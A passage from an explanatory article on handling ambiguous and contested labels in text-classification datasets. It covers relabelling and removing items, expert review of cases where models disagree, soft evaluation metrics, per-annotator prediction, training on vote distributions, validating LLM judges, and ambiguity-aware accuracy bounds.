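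MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, had the highest score on the ambiguous set, 30.9. When the team removed the ambiguous examples and corrected the mislabelled ones, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, while three general-purpose models each rose one place. The drop may be fair, since MiniCheck may have been matching wrong labels. But removing the ambiguous examples also took away ones on which it had matched a defensible label more often than its rivals had. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

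Seo and colleagues sensibly left the four models that had flagged examples out of the ranking, but other models that share their readings can still benefit. The clean-up also raised the share of supported statements from half of the examples to 56%, and from half to 75% in one set of news summaries. Before the clean-up, a language model had already filtered out about 42% of the collected examples because their statements were ambiguous or impossible to verify on their own.

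Choosing test items that models fail has the opposite bias. Some benchmark builders do this to make a test harder, but Bowman and Dahl object that a new model can then top the leaderboard just by making different mistakes from the model used to choose the items. Such a test also collects mislabelled items, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined sets of images chosen this way. Its two judges called 35.6% of the images mislabelled and left 22% undecided. Accepting the corrected labels as well as the originals raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%.

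A team that uses models to find doubtful test posts can limit the circularity by hiding the models' predictions from reviewers, having reviewers also check a random sample of unflagged posts, and deciding what to do with ambiguous posts without regard to which label the models predicted. It should also publish scores on both the original and the cleaned test set, so that readers can see which models benefited.

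### Deleting posts from training data

Leonardelli and colleagues tested how contested tweets affect training. They made three sets of 900 tweets, one for each level of annotator agreement, and balanced each set across topics and between offensive and inoffensive tweets. They then fine-tuned BERT on different combinations of these sets, either directly or after training it on a larger corpus of abusive tweets. The test set contained all three levels of agreement.

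| Votes on the training tweets | Number of tweets | F1, these tweets only | F1, larger corpus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 900 | 0.746 | 0.757 |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 | 0.753 |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 | 0.683 |
| 3–2, with random labels | 900 | 0.505 | 0.576 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| All three levels | 2,700 | 0.745 | 0.752 |

The labels from 3–2 votes were much better than random ones, so the workers' narrow majorities were informative. But adding the tweets with these labels to the other 1,800 lowered F1 by 0.010, or by 0.004 when the model had already trained on the larger corpus. These results slightly favour removing contested tweets, although Leonardelli and colleagues, who reported them, argue against it. Because the differences are so small, the main benefit of leaving the tweets out may be saving the cost of labelling them.

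Training on contested tweets gave only a small advantage on contested test tweets. On test tweets with 3–2 votes, the model trained on 900 contested tweets had an F1 of 0.567, compared with 0.552 for the one trained on 900 unanimous tweets. Training on the 1,800 tweets with higher agreement did slightly better (0.574). On unanimous test tweets, the model trained on contested tweets was far behind, at 0.662 against 0.847.

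Removing ambiguous data can improve a system overall but make it worse on one group. In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) removed the most ambiguous human figures in street photographs from a pedestrian detector's training data. The detector then raised fewer false alarms and missed slightly more people, and overall it performed better. But it did worse on people who were largely hidden behind something, because they had made up a disproportionate share of the removed figures. Removing ambiguous posts could similarly make a classifier worse on sarcasm or reclaimed slurs, so a team should check what it is about to remove. Schwirten and colleagues recommend inspecting a sample at several levels of ambiguity before choosing a cut-off.

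### Relabelling training data

Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, tested relabelling on three emotion datasets: GoEmotions, BRIGHTER (social media posts) and XED (film subtitles). They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to review 240 items, 80 from each dataset, of which 180 looked suspicious and 60 were controls. The model saw each item's text and labels and the list of available emotions. They then changed the labels of flagged training items where the model had found an unsupported or missing emotion, and trained a classifier three times on each revised dataset. They left the test labels unchanged, which avoids the circularity described above.

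| Dataset | Training items changed | Share of training set | Change in macro-F1 | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 31 | 0.07% | +0.0023 | 0.0013 |
| BRIGHTER | 10 | 0.36% | −0.0069 | 0.0216 |
| XED | 21 | 0.10% | −0.0014 | 0.0055 |

Scores improved slightly on all three measures for GoEmotions, worsened on all three for BRIGHTER, and were mixed for XED. Of the nine changes, only the rise in macro-F1 on GoEmotions was larger than the variation between runs, and three runs are too few to be sure of it. Öhman and Koufakou conclude that there was no consistent benefit, but point out that this doesn't show that the original labels were right or that a larger revision would fail. With so few items changed, a large effect would have been surprising.

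This doesn't contradict the gains of up to 4% that Nahum and colleagues got from changing training labels. Their task usually had a right answer, and models were good at finding the mistakes. Emotion labels are less clear-cut, so a model that removes an "unsupported" emotion may be removing a rater's reasonable interpretation. Finding out how often this happens would take a much larger experiment, with separate results for mislabelled and ambiguous posts.

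Training on the annotators' votes avoids having to choose a single label for each post. On HateXplain, it didn't improve BERT's accuracy, but it may have made the model less overconfident. On posts whose votes split only between hateful and offensive, Muhumuza and colleagues found that a model trained on majority labels gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for a model trained on vote distributions and 0.50 for one with a separate output for each annotator. The last figure is less impressive because averaging the outputs for 106 annotators tends to lower confidence on any post that divides them. Lower confidence on contested posts would still be useful to a platform that sends uncertain cases to human moderators.

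### Sending the hard cases to experts

When models disagree about a post, it may be most useful to ask an expert for a reason. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* tested this on transcripts of maths tutoring. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook with 29 types of tutoring move. Researchers had six language models label 6,595 new utterances using the first version of the codebook. They then tried several ways of using the cases where the models disagreed to improve that version.

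In the most successful method, each expert labelled 60 of these cases without seeing the models' answers and explained every choice. GPT-5.6 Sol used the labels and explanations to rewrite 24 codebook entries. The six models then labelled 4,032 other utterances, and the researchers compared the models' combined answers with labels the experts had agreed on earlier.

| Codebook used by the models | Accuracy |
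|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a language model alone | 53.1% |
| Rewritten by a language model, with experts editing 12 entries | 53.7% |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% |
| Rewritten from experts' labels and explanations | 64.9% |
| The experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

A language model working alone didn't improve the codebook, even though it had information about where the models disagreed and why. The paper suggests that it could only guess which side of a boundary the experts would choose. This is also a good reason not to replace a contested gold label with the models' answer, which can show that a boundary is unclear but not where the people who run the project want it to be.

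Each expert spent just under three hours on the 60 cases, compared with an estimated 300 hours on the original project. This comparison overstates the time saved, because the experts had already learned the task during those six months. The experiment also had only two experts, and they did not explain a random set of cases for comparison. It therefore shows that experts' explanations of difficult cases are valuable, but not how much of the improvement came from using model disagreement to choose the cases.

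If an expert reviewing a social media post decides that friendly swearing isn't offensive and writes this down, the team can apply the rule to every similar tweet. If the team relabels only the tweets that models flagged, the corpus will contain labels that follow two different rules for the same kind of post.

### A rule for each kind of post

The evidence supports treating posts differently depending on why their labels are in doubt. Whichever treatment the team chooses, it should keep the original label and votes in the published file so that later users can reverse the change.

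| Kind of post | Test data | Training data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled: careful readers reject the gold label without seeing the models' answer | Correct the label | Correct the label | At least two people have to reread each post |
| Missing context: the thread or an event would settle the label | Add the context and collect new votes, or report the post separately | Add the context if it is cheap to find | Some threads no longer exist, and the model needs the same context |
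| Gap in the codebook: annotators agree what the post means but not which label fits | Have an expert write a rule, then apply it to all similar posts | Do the same | The team has to relabel posts that nobody flagged, and another expert might choose another rule |
| Ambiguous: people still defend different labels after rereading | Keep the post with its votes, and report accuracy on clear posts separately | Keep the votes, or drop the post after checking which topics and labels would shrink | The post needs more votes, and ordinary accuracy no longer covers it |
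| Unresolved: the team can't tell which of these applies | Keep the post and mark it as uncertain | Leave the label alone | The overall score stays harder to interpret |

The rule for dropping ambiguous posts from training data is the least certain, because the evidence for it is mainly small differences in one study of tweets and one of photographs. The rule against deleting them from test data is more certain, because it follows largely from arithmetic.

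Reviewing and relabelling flagged posts is affordable for a test set of ordinary size. Seo and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes per example, and the tutoring experts needed just under three, so two people could review 1,000 posts in roughly 95 to 135 hours of combined work. Collecting ten votes on each post would take another 125 hours at 45 seconds per vote, the minimum that Bowman and Dahl assume for labelling a pair of sentences. At the $15 an hour they use, those votes would cost about $1,900. For a much larger test set, Bowman and Dahl estimate that writing 500,000 examples and collecting ten labels for each would cost over $1 million.

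## Scoring models without a single correct label

Accuracy needs a gold label for every post. When a post doesn't have one, we can compare a model's output with the annotators' vote distribution, with each annotator's own vote, or with all the labels that raters consider reasonable. We can also leave the label open and work out the lowest and highest accuracy the model could have. These four invented posts, each with ten votes on whether it is offensive, show how the scores differ:

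| Post | Text | Votes for "offensive" | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "You people are vermin" | 10 of 10 | Offensive |
| B | "Typical boomer, can't even open a PDF" | 7 of 10 | Offensive |
| C | "Nice work, genius" | 5 of 10 | None |
| D | "Damn, this pizza is good" | 1 of 10 | Not offensive |

A model that labels posts A and B offensive and post D inoffensive has perfect accuracy on the three posts with a gold label, however it labels post C.

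### Distance from the vote distribution

Soft metrics need every annotator's vote and a model that gives each label a probability. In the formulas below, p is the share of annotators who chose a label and q is the probability the model gave that label.

The first two editions of LeWiDi (Learning with Disagreements), a series of shared tasks, scored models by cross-entropy, −Σ p log₂ q, summed over the labels, where lower is better. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped cross-entropy for the 2025 edition, citing work by Rizzi and colleagues that found it had several counterintuitive properties.

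Two oddities are easy to see in the four posts. If a model gives post C a 50% chance of being offensive, it matches the votes exactly, but its cross-entropy is 1.00. If it gives post A an 80% chance, it is 20 points off, but its cross-entropy is only 0.32. The average for a test set therefore rises with the number of contested posts, even for a perfect model. (Subtracting the entropy of the votes corrects this.)

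The other problem is that a single vote can make a model's score infinite. If the model gives post D zero probability of being offensive, the one annotator who called it offensive makes the average for the whole test set infinite. Programmers usually avoid this by replacing zero with a tiny number, but then the penalty depends on the number they choose. That vote adds 1.0 to the score for post D if the number is one in a thousand, and 2.0 if it is one in a million.

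LeWiDi 2025 used Manhattan distance for labels without an order. The distance is Σ|p − q|, where p is the share of annotators who chose each label and q is the probability the model gives that label. It is 0 for a perfect match and at most 2. If a model is certain that post B is offensive, but only 70% of annotators said so, it is 0.3 too high on one label and 0.3 too low on the other, so its distance is 0.6.

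When each post has only a few votes, Manhattan distance can favour overconfident predictions on fairly clear posts. Suppose 80% of all readers would call a post offensive, but only three people vote. All three will say "offensive" 51% of the time, so a model that predicts 100% has a slightly lower expected distance from the votes (0.40) than one that predicts the true 80% (0.41). Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its expected value is lowest for a model that predicts 80%.

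It also ignores the order of the labels. Suppose all the annotators had rated post A 5 on a 1-to-5 scale of offensiveness. A model that puts all its probability on 4 and one that puts it all on 1 would both get the maximum distance of 2. For ordered scales, LeWiDi used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. The first model would score 1 and the second 4. To calculate this distance, we keep a running total of the votes from the bottom of the scale, do the same for the prediction, and sum the absolute differences between the two totals at each step.

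Wasserstein distance treats every step on the scale as equally large, which may not be how annotators used it. Its maximum depends on the length of the scale, so Leonardelli and colleagues warn against comparing scores across datasets. The distance also doesn't penalise a model for averaging opposite readings. If five annotators had rated post C as 1 and five as 5, a model that put all its probability on 3, which nobody chose, would score 2, the same as a model that put it all on 1, which half of them chose.

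### How hedging improves the average

A model's average distance can improve even if the model has learned nothing about which posts are contested. The table shows the probability of "offensive" that three invented models assign to each post. The decisive model always assigns 0% or 100%. The hedging model chooses the same labels but always gives them a probability of 80%. The selective model assigns 0% or 100% to every post except C.

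| Post | Annotators | Decisive | Hedging | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| B | 70% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| C | 50% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Average Manhattan distance | | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Hedging on every post improves the score two fifths as much as the selective model does by recognising post C. Under cross-entropy, the hedging model would score best, because the other two assign zero probability to labels that an annotator chose.

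When a fully decisive model becomes slightly less certain, its Manhattan distance falls on every contested post and every post it got wrong. It rises only on unanimous posts that the model got right. Lower certainty therefore reduces the average distance whenever these unanimous, correctly labelled posts make up less than half of the test set. In HateXplain's test set, 950 posts were contested and BERT got about 194 of the unanimous ones wrong, which adds up to 59% of the posts. If we treat HateXplain's three labels as two, a decisive model with BERT's accuracy could reduce its average distance just by being slightly less certain about every post.

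One safeguard is to publish the score of a simple model that hedges by the same amount on every post. Another is to test whether a model is less certain about contested posts than about unanimous ones. The hedging model would fail this test because it is equally uncertain about all four posts. In the study of Arabic comments, training on vote shares barely improved the models' ability to pick out contested comments.

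### What the shared tasks found

Fifteen teams submitted predictions to the LeWiDi 2025 shared task, where they could predict the vote distribution, the individual annotators' labels, or both. Two of its four datasets contain conversational text. MultiPICo has Twitter and Reddit replies labelled for irony, and the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus has invented exchanges rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6. The other two datasets contain pairs of questions or sentences.

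The table gives results for the four leading teams and two baselines. One baseline guessed at random. The other gave every item the most common vote distribution in the training data or, for individual annotators, the most common label. The error for individual sarcasm ratings is the average distance between the predicted and true ratings, as a share of the scale's range. Lower is better in every column.

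| Entry | Irony: Manhattan distance | Sarcasm: Wasserstein distance | Irony: individual labels wrong | Sarcasm: individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.746 | 28.9% | 0.156 |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 0.792 | 30.0% | 0.172 |
| twinhter | 0.447 | 0.835 | 31.9% | 0.228 |
| McMaster | 0.439 | 0.803 | 31.1% | 0.213 |
| Most common | 0.518 | 1.170 | 31.6% | 0.239 |
| Random | 0.687 | 1.543 | 49.9% | 0.352 |

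Opt-ICL came first overall on both tasks. On irony, its estimate of the share of annotators who found a reply ironic was off by 21 percentage points on average (a distance of 0.422). The baseline that gave every reply the same distribution was off by 26 points, so reading the replies helped only a little. The gain on sarcasm was larger, from the baseline's 1.17 scale points to 0.75.

The irony baselines also show how much a model can gain by predicting a split vote instead of a single label. Giving every annotator the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time, so predicting that label with certainty for every reply would give a Manhattan distance of twice that, 0.632. Predicting the most common vote distribution for every reply scored 0.518, so that distribution must have been a split vote. This lowered the distance by 0.114, more than the further 0.096 that Opt-ICL gained.

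EXIST, a series of shared tasks on sexism in social media posts, uses both hard and soft scores. Six people label each tweet, so votes on whether it is sexist can tie 3–3. The hard score compares a system's answers with the majority label and leaves out ties, while the soft score includes them. If readers in general are evenly divided on a tweet, there is a 31% chance that its six votes tie and the hard score leaves it out. Otherwise, chance decides its majority label.

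In 2023, the winner on hard scores ranked 14th to 16th on soft scores. A system like the decisive model above could produce this result, because a hard score doesn't penalise it for being certain about a tweet that split the annotators 4–2. A team that only needs yes/no decisions may still prefer the hard-score winner, but if it plans to send contested tweets to moderators, it needs a system whose probabilities reflect how much annotators disagree.

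### Predicting each annotator

Two groups of annotators can produce the same 5–5 vote for different reasons, and a vote distribution doesn't record who voted which way. To take into account who cast each vote, we can have a model predict each annotator's label and count how often it is wrong. LeWiDi calculates the share of wrong predictions for each post and averages these shares over the posts.

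A model that predicts the decisive model's answers for all ten annotators gets 9 of the 40 votes on the four posts wrong (22.5%). If it learns from earlier posts that five particular annotators read sarcastic praise as an insult, it can predict all ten votes on post C correctly, which cuts its errors to 4 of 40 (10%).

In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed a widely used design in which one network processes the post and a separate output for each annotator predicts that person's label. They tested it on hate speech and on six emotions from GoEmotions. When they combined the predicted labels into a majority vote, it matched the real majority at least as well as a model trained on majority labels did. Disagreement among the outputs also predicted disagreement among annotators better than the usual estimates of a model's uncertainty did. Muhumuza and colleagues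 trained a similar model on HateXplain. It didn't improve accuracy on contested posts, but they scored it only against majority labels, which leave out the individual judgements such a model is meant to learn.

The three leading LeWiDi systems all predicted each annotator's label, then built the vote distribution from those predictions. Opt-ICL used a fine-tuned language model, with as many of the annotator's earlier labels as possible in the prompt. Including those examples greatly improved its performance, but demographic details such as age and gender made almost no difference. The McMaster system used a smaller model, RoBERTa, and benefited from demographic details, especially nationality and ethnicity.

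On irony, only Opt-ICL predicted individual annotators' labels significantly better than the most-common-label baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators, 506, may be the reason. That seems doubtful, because four entries beat the baseline on the sarcasm corpus, which had more annotators (872) and fewer labels from each (about 37, compared with about 186 for irony). Irony in nine languages may be harder to predict, or the annotators may have been less consistent.

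Inconsistent annotators limit how well any such model can perform, because it can't predict their slips. The people who labelled English tweets for Mozetič and colleagues changed their own label about a fifth of the time. The method also needs an identifier for each annotator and enough of their earlier labels. Every annotator in LeWiDi's test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict the reactions of new people, as a platform would usually need them to do.

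### Training on the votes

A model can also learn from the vote distribution without knowing who cast each vote. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a fairly small language model. For each item, the model writes several answers, each giving a probability for every label, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards.

The reward is H × (1 − D). H is the entropy of the annotators' votes, scaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the votes and the model's probabilities, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they have no label in common. The table compares this with training on majority labels:

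| Data | Measure | Before training | Trained on majority labels | Trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.375 | 0.477 | 0.181 |
| ChaosNLI | F1 | 0.473 | 0.650 | 0.758 |
| GoEmotions | Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.681 | 0.542 | 0.465 |
| GoEmotions | F1 | 0.345 | 0.591 | 0.589 |

The main result is a 62% lower distance than the majority-trained model on ChaosNLI, the inference dataset with 100 votes per item. The majority-trained model's distance had increased during training, but the reduction from the untrained model is still large, at 52%. F1 also fell less between the least and most ambiguous items, by 32% compared with 40% for the majority-trained model.

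On the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, training on votes reduced the distance by 14% but left F1 unchanged. In the other evidence from social media, training on votes likewise made models' probabilities more realistic without making the models better at predicting the majority label. The 100 votes on each ChaosNLI example also give a far more precise target than the few votes on a typical GoEmotions comment.

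Wu and colleagues multiply the reward by H to give ambiguous items more influence, but by their own formula this should make little difference. Their training method subtracts an item's average reward from each of its rewards, then divides the result by the standard deviation of that item's rewards. If H doubles all the rewards for an item, it doubles both the difference from the average and the standard deviation, so the effect cancels out almost entirely.

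The exception is a unanimous item such as post A. Its entropy is 0, so the model gets no reward whatever it predicts and never learns to make confident predictions for such posts. This could encourage hedging. On GoEmotions, the version without H had a slightly lower distance (0.449) but a lower F1 (0.544). On ChaosNLI, adding H raised F1 from 0.686 to 0.758. With 100 votes per item, few items can be unanimous, so the formula gives little reason to expect such a gain. Ordinary variation between training runs may explain some of it.

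### Asking for every reasonable label

All the scores so far assume that an annotator's vote shows what they think of a post. But an annotator who has to choose one answer to a yes/no question about "Nice work, genius" may consider both reasonable. We can instead ask annotators for a response set, meaning every label they consider reasonable, so that they can answer "yes", "no" or both.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, modelled how response sets turn into votes. They were studying judge models, which are language models that rate the output of other AI systems in place of people. Their formula is O = F(Eθ), calculated separately for each item:

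- θ is the share of raters who would settle on each response set if they read carefully.
- E gives the probability that they report a different set by mistake.
- F gives the probability that they choose each label when forced to pick one from their set.
- O is the resulting vote distribution.

If nobody makes mistakes, the share of "offensive" votes is the share of raters who accept only "offensive", plus the share who accept both labels times the probability that those raters pick "offensive". We can't recover these numbers from the votes alone, because many combinations give the same share. A 5–5 vote on post C could come from ten raters who accept both labels, or from five who accept only "offensive" and five who accept only the other label.

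This can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge model. Suppose that people and two judge models, each run many times, rate post C as follows:

| | Accept only "offensive" | Accept only "not offensive" | Accept both | Pick "offensive" if they accept both | Forced choice: "offensive" | Response set includes "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
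| Judge 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Judge 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | n/a | 50% | 50% |

Judge 1's assessment of the post exactly matches people's, but it tends to choose "offensive" when it must pick one label. Judge 2 never accepts both labels. Standard validation compares forced choices, so it ranks Judge 2 higher because that judge's choices match people's votes perfectly. But if a platform wants to review any post that more than 60% of people could reasonably call offensive, only Judge 1 makes the right decision on post C.

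Guerdan and colleagues tested this on Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites with several toxicity ratings each. In the early version of the paper, which used five commercial models, standard validation picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method picked. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers nine models and 11 rating tasks, and reports a largest shortfall of 31%. The code repository of the same name, by lguerdan, includes an example in which the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice.

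The comparison depends partly on an assumption about how many raters would have accepted a second label, because existing datasets usually contain only forced choices. The repository's example for Civil Comments includes a setting for this assumption. It would be better to collect both forced choices and all the labels raters would accept on a sample, and lguerdan suggests that about 100 paired ratings are enough for a reasonable reconstruction. For teams with only forced choices, the repository recommends comparing vote distributions by Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance used for SHALA-LLM) instead of comparing single labels.

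The model also assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and choose between two acceptable labels in the same way. This is unlikely to hold for offensive language, where a cautious rater may call every doubtful post offensive and a more relaxed one may call them all inoffensive.

With response sets, someone still has to decide which label matters and how many people must accept it. In the example, 90% of people accept "offensive" for post C, but 90% also accept "not offensive", so both labels pass a 60% threshold. Adding a "maybe" option to a yes/no question would record the same information if raters used it, but the McGill annotators rarely chose "complicated".

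### Leaving the label open

The range that Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting, which counts every ambiguous text first as "no" and then as "yes", doesn't need vote distributions or response sets, only a decision about which texts are ambiguous. They call its two ends ambiguity-aware bounds. For a yes/no label, let Yᵢ be 1 if text i is a "yes", and let Aᵢ be 1 if the text is ambiguous. With N texts, the share of "yes" texts lies between

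(1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ and (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ + Aᵢ].

If only post C is ambiguous, between 50% and 75% of the four posts are offensive. If post B is ambiguous too, the range is 25% to 75%. Nakamura and colleagues recommend calling a text ambiguous whenever a reviewer can't rule out a second defensible label, because calling a clear text ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary, while missing an ambiguous one can make it too narrow.

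Reviewing every post would be expensive, so one method uses disagreement among models as a first guess at how many posts are ambiguous, then corrects it with a random sample. Suppose models flag 250 of 1,000 posts as ambiguous. People then review 200 posts chosen at random, of which the models had flagged 50, and find 60 ambiguous. The models undercounted by ten in a fifth of the data, so the corrected estimate is 250 + 10/0.2 = 300. This works for totals, even when the models are poor detectors, but it doesn't show which of the unreviewed posts are ambiguous.

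A team could instead pick one annotator's vote at random for each text, calculate the result, and repeat this many times. Nakamura and colleagues object that when several labels are defensible, the average result depends on how much weight each label gets, and the text doesn't determine those weights. Calculating the bounds doesn't require choosing weights.

The bounds were developed for averages and regressions. The earlier range for a model's accuracy adapts them by setting Yᵢ to 1 when the model labels a clear post correctly. If a model gets 630 of 700 clear posts right and another 300 posts are ambiguous, its accuracy on all 1,000 posts lies between 63% and 93%.

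The width of this range, 30 points, equals the share of ambiguous posts. It is the same for every model and doesn't shrink as the test set grows. The upper end of the range can lie above the accuracy ceiling because it counts a lucky match on every ambiguous post.

Even a range this wide is enough for some decisions. If a platform requires 60% accuracy, the model passes however the ambiguous posts are labelled, and if it requires 95%, the model fails. If it requires 80%, the result depends on the labels of the ambiguous posts, which nobody can determine, so the platform needs to write a clearer rule or change its requirement.

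The ranges can also help us compare models, sometimes even when they overlap. Suppose a second model gets 560 of the clear posts right, so its accuracy is between 56% and 86%. The two models' ranges overlap by 23 points, but only the ambiguous posts that they answer differently can change the gap between them. If they differ on 40 of the 300 ambiguous posts, the first model leads by between 3 and 11 points, whatever the labels are. If they differ on 100, the first model could be anywhere from 3 points behind to 17 points ahead, so we can't tell which is more accurate.

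Even a small share of ambiguous texts can leave a research question unanswered. Nakamura and colleagues applied their bounds to 4,525 passages about climate change from speeches at the United Nations, asking which countries present it as a security issue. They judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen passages (12%) ambiguous. An estimated difference between groups of countries could change from positive to negative depending on how they labelled the ambiguous passages. Two standard methods produced much narrower ranges, but only because they assumed that each passage had one correct label.
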